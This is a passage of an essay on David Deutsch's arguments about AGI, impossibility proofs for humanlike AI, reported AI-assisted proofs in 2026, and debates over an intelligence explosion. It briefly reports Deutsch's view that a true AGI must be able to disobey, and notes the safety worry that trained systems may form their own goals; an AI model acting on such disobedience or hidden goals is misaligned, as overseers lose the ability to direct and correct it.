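However, language models can do at least a crude version of guessing and criticising. A model picks each piece of text partly at random, according to the probabilities it assigns, so it often writes an idea that nobody has written before. The same program or a second one can then look for mistakes and discard the failures.

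Deutsch accepts that combining old ideas can produce something truly new. When Naval Ravikant, an investor, raised the popular saying that creativity is just mixing things together, Deutsch objected only to the word "just". People build skyscrapers out of old materials and old ideas, but nobody could have found a skyscraper among the things their ancestors knew when they were banging rocks together. He said the same about evolution, in which random variation and natural selection created the pterodactyl's ability to fly from ancestors that had no such ability. Since he accepts that a series of mindless steps can create something new, he can't dismiss AI simply because each of its steps is mindless, or because a model mixes together what people have already written.

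Deutsch also contrasts explanation with evolution. Evolution has to move in small steps, and every intermediate animal has to survive. That is why no species has evolved a way to deflect asteroids, which hit too rarely for natural selection to act on. Deutsch thinks explanations let people skip the intermediate steps. An engineer can propose a different tail for an aeroplane in one sentence, without building a series of intermediate aeroplanes, most of which would crash.

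A computer search is more like the engineer than the animal, because nothing has to stay alive while it goes through failed attempts. A program can try a million broken proofs before it finds a good one. It is harder to say whether the program criticises its attempts as an engineer does, because Deutsch thinks that good criticism is creative too.

### Why he would give up training towards a goal

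Nearly all AI developers choose something they can measure and train a system to do better at it. Deutsch wrote that anyone who wants AGI will have to drop this technique.

Deutsch used chess as an example, arguing that programmers have improved chess programs since 1948 by confining them ever more narrowly to moves likely to lead to a win. An AGI could also play chess well, but it might decide halfway through that an interesting move was better than a winning one, or invent a new game, or refuse to play. Programmers had designed such thoughts out of the chess program. In a passage from his essay reprinted in the blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014), he complained that computer scientists were building minds on "essentially behaviourist lines". Behaviourists were psychologists who studied how animals respond to stimuli and rewards, without considering what the animals might be thinking.

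The 2012 essay also has a more general argument. Suppose a programmer wants a program that can explain dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. If the programmer gave the program a list of acceptable explanations, none of them would be new, because the programmer would have had to work them out first.

This conclusion is hasty, because people can often recognise a right answer without knowing it in advance. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. A programmer can therefore set a fixed, testable goal without knowing what the answer will be.

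But his argument still applies where nobody can state what makes an answer good. A program could check whether a theory of dark matter fits the measurements, but countless contrived theories would pass. Deutsch wants a good explanation, meaning one whose details are all needed, so that changing any of them would spoil it. No one knows how to turn that into a scoring rule. He also thinks that people revise their goals as they learn. He told Sana's interviewers that a gardener has no fixed idea of a garden and keeps guessing what it should be while working on it.

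Deutsch also doesn't see how to test for thinking. A program could be trained to keep a human judge unsure whether it is a person, but he sees no reason to expect that the longer it succeeds, the closer it is to being one. He says an AGI must also be able to disobey, which is hard to teach because pupils who attend compulsory disobedience lessons are obeying. He thinks that making an AGI will be more like bringing up a child than like writing software.

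This reasoning has a gap, however, because what a process rewards can be very different from what its products think about. Natural selection rewards only the copying of genes, yet it produced people who take vows of celibacy and others who spend their lives on prime numbers. A fixed outside criterion doesn't prevent a system from having its own goals, which is what worries many AI safety researchers.

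### Evolution had no theory

Evolution is also the clearest counterexample to the claim that an explanation has to come first. Natural selection, which involves no understanding, produced the first thinkers before anyone had explained thinking.

Deutsch knows this and has an unusual explanation. He thinks creativity evolved because it let people learn complicated culture from each other, as the watcher did with the fire. For hundreds of thousands of years they used it for almost nothing else. Their societies suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that hardly anyone lived to see anything improve.

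In the 2019 chapter he asked whether programmers could repeat the process by letting AGIs evolve from a population of simulated apes. He didn't say this was impossible, but he wrote that if it succeeded, it would be the most immoral experiment in history, because nobody knows how to do it without causing enormous suffering. Nobody knows how to keep the simulated people from getting stuck in a static society, either.

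In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why, if only a general intelligence can suffer, people couldn't stop the simulation as soon as one appears. Deutsch replied that there would be no clear moment to stop, since the creatures would already be suffering while they used their creativity only to copy each other. This moral objection may be a good reason not to try, but a builder who didn't share it, or didn't notice the problem, could go ahead without any theory of thought. Deutsch's fourth step is therefore too strong, because people might not need the theory to grow an AGI in a simulation, even though they would need it to write one by hand.

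In 2012 Deutsch had also argued that programmers who use evolution have to score each candidate, and that they couldn't automate a test for humanlike conversation without already having an AGI to act as the judge. But natural selection produced general intelligence without such a judge. It emerged as a side effect because animals that coped with their surroundings left more descendants.

Today's training methods don't simulate evolution, but they resemble it in that developers select systems by results without understanding how those systems work. Training even has an advantage, because backpropagation calculates which small changes would help, whereas mutations are random. Training could still fail where evolution succeeded, since evolution had an entire planet and a very long time, and training on text may reward the wrong things. But an argument that training must fail can't rest on developers'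 lack of understanding, because any such argument needs a reason that wouldn't also have ruled out evolution.

Deutsch also found a reason for optimism in evolution. At the end of the 2012 essay, he argued that because humans can create explanations and other apes can't, the information behind this ability must lie in the small differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concluded that a single idea might be all that is missing, although it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone has ever had. The two genomes differ by a single letter in about 35 million places, and at two bits a letter, those letters would fit in under nine megabytes.

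That number is easy to misread because a chimpanzee already has eyes, memory, social skills and much else that a thinking machine might need, and the genes for these are among those it shares with humans. The genetic difference between the species can therefore be small even if the full instructions for a thinking machine are long.

### Whether an AGI could think thoughts that people can't

Deutsch also holds that an AGI could never think anything that a human with the same speed and memory couldn't think.

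He splits this into a hardware half and a software half. The hardware half rests on universality. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program step by step, so a human brain can perform any computation that any machine can. The software half is the claim that no idea is beyond human understanding in principle. In the interview with Patel, Deutsch mentioned the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that aliens might grasp things as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replied that if such thoughts needed a special part of the brain, engineers could build a device that sent the same signals and connect it to a human brain.

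Patel asked why, in that case, people differ so much. He cited a survey in which between a fifth and a quarter of American adults couldn't do tasks like finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they too could come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could, apart from people with brain damage. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. He thinks people differ in what they have learned and what they want.

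Then Patel brought up identical twins raised in different families. Their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, roughly the same as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that adults might respond, perhaps without noticing, to some trait that twins share, and that this treatment might shape the twins' intelligence. He couldn't say what the trait was. By his own standard this is a poor explanation, because he could adjust the unknown trait to fit almost any result. Patel's explanation, that genes affect how easily people learn, is simpler.

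Even if Patel is right about the twins, that doesn't refute the universality claim. A slow learner might still learn the same things eventually, and Deutsch is talking about what minds could do with unlimited time and memory. But the claim then has little bearing on what anyone will see. Suppose a computer does a trillion simple operations in one second. A person doing one operation a second by hand has the same range in Deutsch's sense, but would need about 32,000 years to do the same work.

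Deutsch's claim leaves room for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. He told Sana's interviewers that a pure mathematician who could think ten times as fast would think ten times as much, though an astronomer would still have to wait three years for a satellite's data. He expects people to keep up by attaching the same fast hardware to themselves. Nobody has the technology to do this, and an AGI that ran on ordinary computers would have a head start.

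### The test that Altman proposed

Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* is a favourite of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the two spoke at an event on 24 September 2025. Altman asked about a hypothetical future model, GPT-8, that solves quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory, which physicists have worked on for about a century.

According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, Altman added that the model would also be able to tell the story of how it had done it, which problems it had been thinking about, and why it had decided to work on that one. It would still look like an ordinary language model. Asked whether that would make it an AGI, Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

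Windows Central objected that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. That would be a fair criticism of most tests, but Deutsch cares more about the story behind the solution than about the physics. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he said that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story, and that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations. A model that solved a problem because somebody typed it in would not have made that choice, which he considers essential.

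Deutsch had told Sana's interviewers that the sign of progress towards AGI would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, not anything in a machine. But he has agreed that GPT-8 would be an AGI if it passed Altman's test. If it passed while its developers still couldn't explain how it thinks, he would also have to agree that people had built an AGI without the theory. Neither man seems to have dwelt on this consequence of Deutsch's answer.

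### What AI has found in mathematics

No model has solved quantum gravity. But in the fourteen months after that conversation, AI systems settled several famous mathematical questions, three of which are useful test cases.

The first is Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give $n - 1$ such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly $2n$. Erdős found arrangements that do slightly better, and conjectured that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the count always stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The model proved that for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, there are arbitrarily large arrangements of points that exceed this limit.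 People had supplied the question, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

The second is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list using only addition and multiplication. One such rule sends $(x, y)$ to $(x,\; y + x^2)$. It stretches every small region by the same factor, 1, and another such rule undoes it by sending $(x, y)$ to $(x,\; y - x^2)$. The conjecture was that whenever a rule's stretching factor is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another such rule undoes it. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions, which anyone can check with some algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao remarked that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

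The third is the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. It limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is the standard estimate of that number, the hypothesis implies that

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{1}{8\pi}\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$$

for all $x$ above about 2,700. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

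On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof while working with Claude. He released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that this is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. The proof runs to 17 million lines, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day, and it passed.

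MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account of who did what. The problem had attracted him since he was a student. He chose where to look, beginning with a simpler version of the mathematics and then moving to a setting that might let him combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

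### Are these explanations?

The three results differ a good deal by Deutsch's standards. Other mathematicians could read and follow the unit distance proof. The Jacobian counterexample shows that a conjecture is false, but a reader can confirm this without learning why the conjecture fails or how anyone would think of the counterexample.

The Riemann proof is the strangest case. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for people to read came to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at a hundred pages a day would take almost seven years. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they can't yet say why in a form anyone could understand. The proof may still contain an explanation. When AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis,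 a central assumption in computer science, in October 2026, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, but nobody has yet done this for the Riemann hypothesis.

Deutsch could answer that proving a given theorem is like winning at chess, since the goal is fixed and a program can tell when it has been reached. He described mental arithmetic to Sana's interviewers as a mindless game with a well-defined objective. But proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard to put in the same category as adding 357 to 753. And he told Naval that people create mathematical knowledge by conjecture, just as they create knowledge of physics or psychology.

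These two views create a dilemma for Deutsch. Mathematicians needed creative guesses to make progress on such problems, and many of the best failed. If an AI system succeeded by making its own creative guesses, a known method does what he said no known method does. If it succeeded in some other way, machines can make important discoveries without what he calls thinking, and the lack of a theory of thinking will hold them back less than his argument suggests.

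Deutsch might say that people did the creative part. That is plausible for the Riemann hypothesis, where Alpöge chose the direction, but much less so for the unit distance problem, where people supplied the question and checked the answer.

None of the three results passes Altman's test, because the test also requires the model to choose its own problem. Erdős asked about unit distances eighty years ago, and Alpöge picked the Riemann hypothesis because he had wanted to solve it since he was a student. This is a shortcoming, and it fits METR's finding that models were poor at designing useful new tests of AI systems. No one has yet shown a model that finds a question nobody has asked, explains why it matters, and turns out to be right.

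### What could show that he is wrong

Patel asked Deutsch what would falsify his belief that all interesting problems are soluble. Deutsch answered that it was a philosophical theory, so no experiment could prove it wrong. He thinks people should judge such theories by argument. His views on AGI are partly philosophical in this sense, but evidence bears on parts of them.

Deutsch believes that a general intelligence chooses its own problems. Observers could look for this, but a language model can always produce an appealing story about why it took an interest in something, and the story might be false. The developers would need records of what the system actually did, and a setup in which nobody had hinted at the problem. Deutsch's claim that thinking must be explained before it can be programmed would be refuted if a system met Altman's conditions before anyone had published that explanation.

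Deutsch's claim about what thinking is can't fail in this way, because anyone can dismiss each new achievement as mindless on the grounds that a machine did it. He guarded against this to some extent by agreeing to Altman's test, which is more than many sceptics have done.

Deutsch told Patel that anybody who claims something is impossible needs to explain why. His own explanation of why training can't produce a thinker is that fixed goals narrow what a system can consider, and evolution is a serious problem for that explanation. He also told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it. But without a theory, nobody knows which direction is right, so it is difficult to see how he can be so sure that language models are going in nearly the opposite one. He would say that this is a conjecture and not a proof, which is fair, but that is a weak basis for ruling out the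 main approach in the field.

Deutsch's argument doesn't imply a timeline for AGI. He told Sana's interviewers that he wished there were enough theoretical progress for him even to estimate whether it will take a long time or a short one. His remark that developers are "nowhere near" AGI is his impression of the field, and he hasn't derived it from his philosophy.

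## Two arguments that a humanlike mind cannot be built at all

Deutsch thinks the laws of physics guarantee that a program for a mind exists, and that people lack only the idea they need to write it. Other critics think no idea would be enough. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues accept that thinking may be a kind of computation, but say they have proved that nobody could train a computer to do it in a realistic amount of time. The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no mathematics can describe a mind well enough to put one in a computer. If either argument works, it is a much stronger objection than the lack of a theory, because finding a theory would not make a humanlike mind possible to build.

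### Problems that take too long

The first argument comes from complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. One such problem, called 3-SAT, involves a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, such as "A on, B on or C off", and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find a setting of the switches that satisfies every rule, or to show that there isn't one.

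Three switches have eight possible settings, and each rule excludes exactly one of them. The example excludes only "A off, B off, C on". Seven different rules therefore leave one answer and eight leave none, which can be checked by trying all eight settings. But every extra switch doubles the number of settings. A computer that tries a trillion settings a second could need 13 days for 60 switches and 40 billion years for 100. The best methods known before October 2026 were much faster, taking about $1.307^n$ steps for $n$ switches. At a trillion steps a second, that is less than a second for 100 switches but over two quadrillion years for 300.

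Checking a proposed answer is easy, because the computer only has to go through the rules. NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. A problem is NP-hard if a quick way of solving it would give a quick way of solving everything in NP, and 3-SAT is one of thousands of examples. Most experts believe that no NP-hard problem has a quick method that always works, but nobody has proved it. Proving it would show that P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, is not equal to NP.

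### Training a computer to act like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who wants to train a humanlike AI on records of what people do. Each record pairs a situation $s$ with a behaviour $b$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the source the records come from. Out of all possible behaviours $B$, people in situation $s$ might choose any in a smaller set $B_s$. The engineer has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, for which

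$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \;\geq\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

where $n$ is the length of the description of a situation, in bits.

The fraction on the right is the score from random guessing. If people might do any five of a hundred possible things, guessing scores 5%. The program has to beat that by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which can be tiny as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. The engineer only has to succeed with a probability that meets the same low standard.

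Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that their engineer has records without errors or bias, can use any machine learning method that anyone has invented or ever will, and has a guarantee that a good enough program exists. Real developers work with scraped web pages and have no such guarantee. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable under these favorable conditions, the real task must be at least as hard.

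### How the proof works

The proof uses a result from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), which van Rooij and colleagues present as a puzzle they call Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples of $n$-bit questions with yes-or-no answers, and a guarantee that either a short, fast program gets every question right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which is true. In one version, "noticeably" means scoring above $1/2 + 2^{-\sqrt{n}}$, which is about 50.1% for 100-bit questions.

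One would think it easy to tell perfection from coin-tossing, but the puzzle is NP-hard. The proof then goes like this:

1. Suppose somebody has a quick method of training humanlike AI.
2. Give that method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the questions as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Run it several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
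4. If the best program clearly beats a coin, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, the training method should find a program that does better than a coin flip at least once in enough runs. If no short program can beat a coin flip, the method will never find one that does. A quick way to train humanlike AI would therefore also be a quick way to solve an NP-hard puzzle, so the training problem is NP-hard too.

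According to the abstract, this "formally" proves intractability, but the conclusion also needs an unproved assumption. Hirahara's result and the procedure above both use random choices, so the assumption has to be that no quick randomised method solves every problem in NP ($\text{NP} \not\subseteq \text{BPP}$). This is slightly stronger than assuming that P and NP are different, but nearly all theorists accept both assumptions, so the weakness is minor.

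Van Rooij and colleagues write that any AI system people build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and will be a "decoy" that looks humanlike only until someone tests it properly. They also reject the idea of building a mind one ability at a time, because anyone who could quickly make the pieces and fit them together would have a quick method for building the whole. But they don't call a humanlike machine impossible in principle. They compare it to a flying pig, so in the terms of the first section they think it improbable.

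### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that van Rooij and colleagues use $\mathcal{D}$ to mean two different things. It is a source of human behaviour in their description of the engineer's task, but a source of examples for Perfect-vs-Chance in step 2 of the proof. They say Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition", so a method that is good at learning from people might be useless on those examples, and the contradiction would not arise.

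The proof is valid if the training method has to work on any source of data that a computer can sample quickly, and the paper's appendix does require it to work "regardless of the distribution". So the theorem rules out any single quick method that learns something useful from every such source for which a good short program exists. This kind of limit was already known. Leslie Valiant showed in 1984 that some easily computed rules are ones no one can quickly learn from examples. Ciphers are the standard case, since a short program can produce messages that look random to anyone without the key.

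To show that the proof rules out too much, Guerzhoy replaces "humanlike behaviour" with "the right labels for ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that computers can't learn to label those photographs, but AlexNet learned to do so in 2012. It would even imply that a computer can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

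The switch puzzle shows the same mistake on a smaller scale. If every rule names only two switches, a computer can solve the puzzle quickly at any size. To know whether a particular set of puzzles is hard, one has to look at those puzzles, because NP-hardness describes only the worst cases. Nobody has ruled out that we live in a world where problems in NP are hard in the worst case but easy on average, which the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo named Heuristica. *Learning Theory in Heuristica and Pessiland* (Nanashima, 2023) discusses this possibility.

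In their defence, van Rooij and colleagues don't allow completely arbitrary data, only data that a computer could generate quickly. If thinking is computation, human behaviour plausibly belongs to that class. But the class also contains ciphers and endless varieties of gibberish, so human behaviour could be learnable even though some members of the class are not.

A better defence would start from the fact that a person with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure, including encrypting a message. Human behaviour may therefore contain the unlearnable cases after all. Guerzhoy answers that people need the paper because they can hold so little in their heads, and that records showing the written steps may be much easier to learn from. If the records leave out both the steps and a secret key, no method can predict the result. But another person couldn't predict it either, so a machine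 that also fails is no less humanlike.

He thinks a repaired proof would need to define "humanlike" exactly and account for inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Averaged over every conceivable set of data, no learning method beats any other, but only some of those sets occur in the world, and a method can do better on them if its bias suits them. The network that did well on ImageNet, for example, looks for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs. Some other bias may suit human behaviour, and nobody has proved that none does or that developers can't find it.

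Children learn to behave like people in a few years, mostly by watching and talking to people. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then a child's brain is a physical device that solves the learning problem for actual human data. They could reply that evolution took a very long time to produce that device. That is true, but the question then becomes how long engineers would need to find a suitable learner, and the theorem has no bearing on that.

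Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn to be humanlike, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Nobody seems to have published a repaired proof, but cognitive scientists still cite the theorem as a reason AI can't scale up to human thinking.

### What changed in October 2026

Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to situations of real-world complexity will take an "astronomical" amount of resources. NP-hardness alone doesn't give a figure for the resources needed. To get one, theorists usually added the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is that every method of solving 3-SAT needs, in the worst case, at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. If it is true, better methods could reduce $c$, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially.

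On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis, with a proof that the company had checked in Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of the new method as roughly

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)$$

The divisor $\sqrt{\log n}$ grows slowly but without bound, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the outside checking, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi to help check the refutation of their own idea. The journalist 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version impossible to read, so the team wrote a clearer one before publication.

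The theorem about humanlike AI doesn't use the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It needs only $\text{NP} \not\subseteq \text{BPP}$, which the refutation leaves alone, and P versus NP is still open. The theorem is therefore exactly as good as it was before. What has gone is the usual reason for thinking that an NP-hard problem must take exponential time. A problem can lack a quick method and still be much cheaper than that, as the middle column here illustrates:

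| Size of problem, $n$ | Quick: $n^3$ steps | In between: $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps | Exponential: $2^n$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^6$ | $2 \times 10^{13}$ | $10^{30}$ |
| 1,000 | $10^9$ | $10^{30}$ | $10^{301}$ |

At a trillion steps a second, the middle entry for size 100 takes about 20 seconds, while the exponential one takes 40 billion years. Both are intractable in the theorist's sense, because both grow faster than any fixed power of $n$. So the fact that a problem is intractable does not, on its own, show that solving it at a particular size takes an astronomical number of steps.

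This gives optimists little help, though, because the saving is minute: $\sqrt{\log n}$ is only about 4 when $n$ is a million. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the new method's own settings that even the better of its two versions just tries every possibility when a puzzle has fewer than $2^{131071}$ switches and rules. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a puzzle that size. A sceptic could also switch to a slightly weaker hypothesis, such as that 3-SAT needs at least $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps for large $n$. The new method doesn't contradict that hypothesis, which would support the sceptic's argument almost as well.

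The refutation is more useful as a warning against overconfidence in unproven assumptions. Szeider, who didn't judge the proof, noted that if it is correct, every lower bound on running time that assumed the hypothesis rests on a false premise. Researchers had been building on the hypothesis for 27 years. The assumption behind the theorem about humanlike AI has gone unrefuted for longer and has more evidence behind it, but it is also unproven. Guerzhoy's objection is more serious for van Rooij and colleagues, because it holds whether or not P equals NP.

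### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Smith, who teaches at the University at Buffalo, make their case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). The revised second edition keeps the same core argument, according to its publisher's description on PhilPeople. In outline:

1. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate that system in software.
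3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No mathematics can model a complex system that well.
5. So nobody can build an AGI, let alone anything smarter.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when averages over time or over many cases lose essential information about it, and when what it does next can depend on its whole history as well as its present state. Conversation is an example, because the meaning of a remark may depend on a joke somebody made an hour earlier. They conclude that no distribution exists that could supply adequate training data for language. Van Rooij and colleagues give their engineer such a distribution, so the two impossibility arguments differ on this point before the mathematics in either begins.

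Saba (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, called the book "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* looked for the best book-length case against imminent, world-ending AI and chose this one, but was much less convinced than Landgrebe and Smith would like, because it is an open question whether some mathematics could fully model complex systems.

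The most detailed criticism comes from Rapaport (2023), one of Smith's colleagues at Buffalo. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* points out that "cannot" in the fourth premise could mean either that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems or that no method of modelling them could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim, and they compare AGI to a perpetual-motion machine. But the laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion, and Rapaport finds no comparable law or proof in the book. The book surveys existing methods, argues that each one fails, and then cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities for the claim that no better mathematics will come.

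The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the* (2022) reports Smith as saying that getting past these barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. He may be right about the difficulty. But people did invent calculus, and hardly anyone a century earlier could have said what it would look like. If a big enough discovery could defeat the argument, then it supports only the claim that a humanlike mind is improbable or far off, and gives no way to tell which of the two.

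Rapaport's even better objection to the third premise is that nobody needs a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith write that any approximation of a complex system is bound to fail because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". This is often true of predictions. If a weather forecast starts with an error of one part in a million and the error doubles every day, the forecast is worthless within three weeks. But a simulation that no longer matches the real weather can still produce realistic storms. An AI doesn't need to predict what a particular person will think next Tuesday to be intelligent, and neither does a person.

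Later events have also weakened the book's claims about language. Landgrebe and Smith held, according to Rapaport, that people couldn't even begin to collect enough data to train a network that gave suitable replies to any given conversation taken as a whole. The book came out in August 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Rapaport thinks language models only appear to understand what they write, but he concedes that ChatGPT arguably does produce such replies. Landgrebe and Smith could respond that ChatGPT doesn't understand its replies, but that wouldn't support their argument about training, which depended on the claim about data.

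### Superintelligence without a humanlike mind

Both arguments are about machines that copy people, but a machine could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence by performing well enough, without copying anyone. The theorem's scoring rule counts a response as correct only if a person might have given it. Suppose one of the situations is a request to settle the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Before October 2026, people responded by saying they didn't know, or by trying and failing, so a machine that replied with a refutation would have lost marks. A superintelligence would often fail this test because it could solve problems that people can't.

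Developers don't rely only on copying human behaviour. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever scores well, whether or not a person would have done it. So even if someone repairs the proof, a theorem about how hard it is to match human behaviour covers only part of how people build AI.

Landgrebe and Smith reject alternatives to emulating the brain, but Rapaport replies that there may be other routes to AGI. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport compares their argument to proving that no ladder can reach the moon and concluding that nobody will ever get there.

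Sceptics still have two good replies. First, the brain's existence is not evidence that a machine that works differently is possible. Second, even a machine that is nothing like a brain would have to act among complex systems, including economies, wars and people, which Landgrebe and Smith say no mathematics can predict.

That second reply applies equally to people. Nobody has a complete model of an economy, yet some investors and finance ministers do better than others. Rapaport argues that partial models are an advantage, since an animal or a machine that tried to take in everything would be too overwhelmed to act. A superintelligence would still be wrong about a great deal, but it would have to be wrong far less often than the best humans, and some critics think that the world doesn't allow such a large improvement.

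## The argument that machines will not go far beyond human intelligence

Many critics of superintelligence accept that machines could one day match people. They doubt that machines would then pull far ahead. Their usual target is an argument from 1965 by the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. It goes like this:

1. Suppose people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than anybody at every intellectual activity.
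2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.

Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow, which is the original version of recursive self-improvement. Newport calls recursive self-improvement a substitute for explaining how to build the first machine, and Good did simply assume that someone had built it.

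But even if the first machine can be built, the explosion doesn't necessarily follow. Suppose the first machine scores 1 on some scale of intelligence, the next adds a half, the one after that a quarter, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, yet none reaches 2. Good's argument works only if the improvements don't shrink too quickly, and he gave no reason why they wouldn't.

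### Why Thorstad expects growth to slow

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most careful case that the gains from self-improvement would shrink. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues against the claim that self-improving AI will get smarter at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may get close to human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow.

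He begins by calculating that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. People who expect an explosion therefore usually assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising and intelligence becomes infinite on a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

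Curves like this have fitted real data before. In 1960 three researchers found that world population had been growing hyperbolically and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Growth began to slow within a decade of the prediction, and when that date passed last month, the population was a little over eight billion.

Thorstad expects AI to slow down too, mainly because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but they had to spend far more to do it, because the productivity of their research fell by a factor of eighteen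 between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad adds that using AIs as researchers wouldn't help, because the easy ideas run out no matter who does the research.

He also expects bottlenecks. If a fraction $p$ of a job can go $s$ times faster and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

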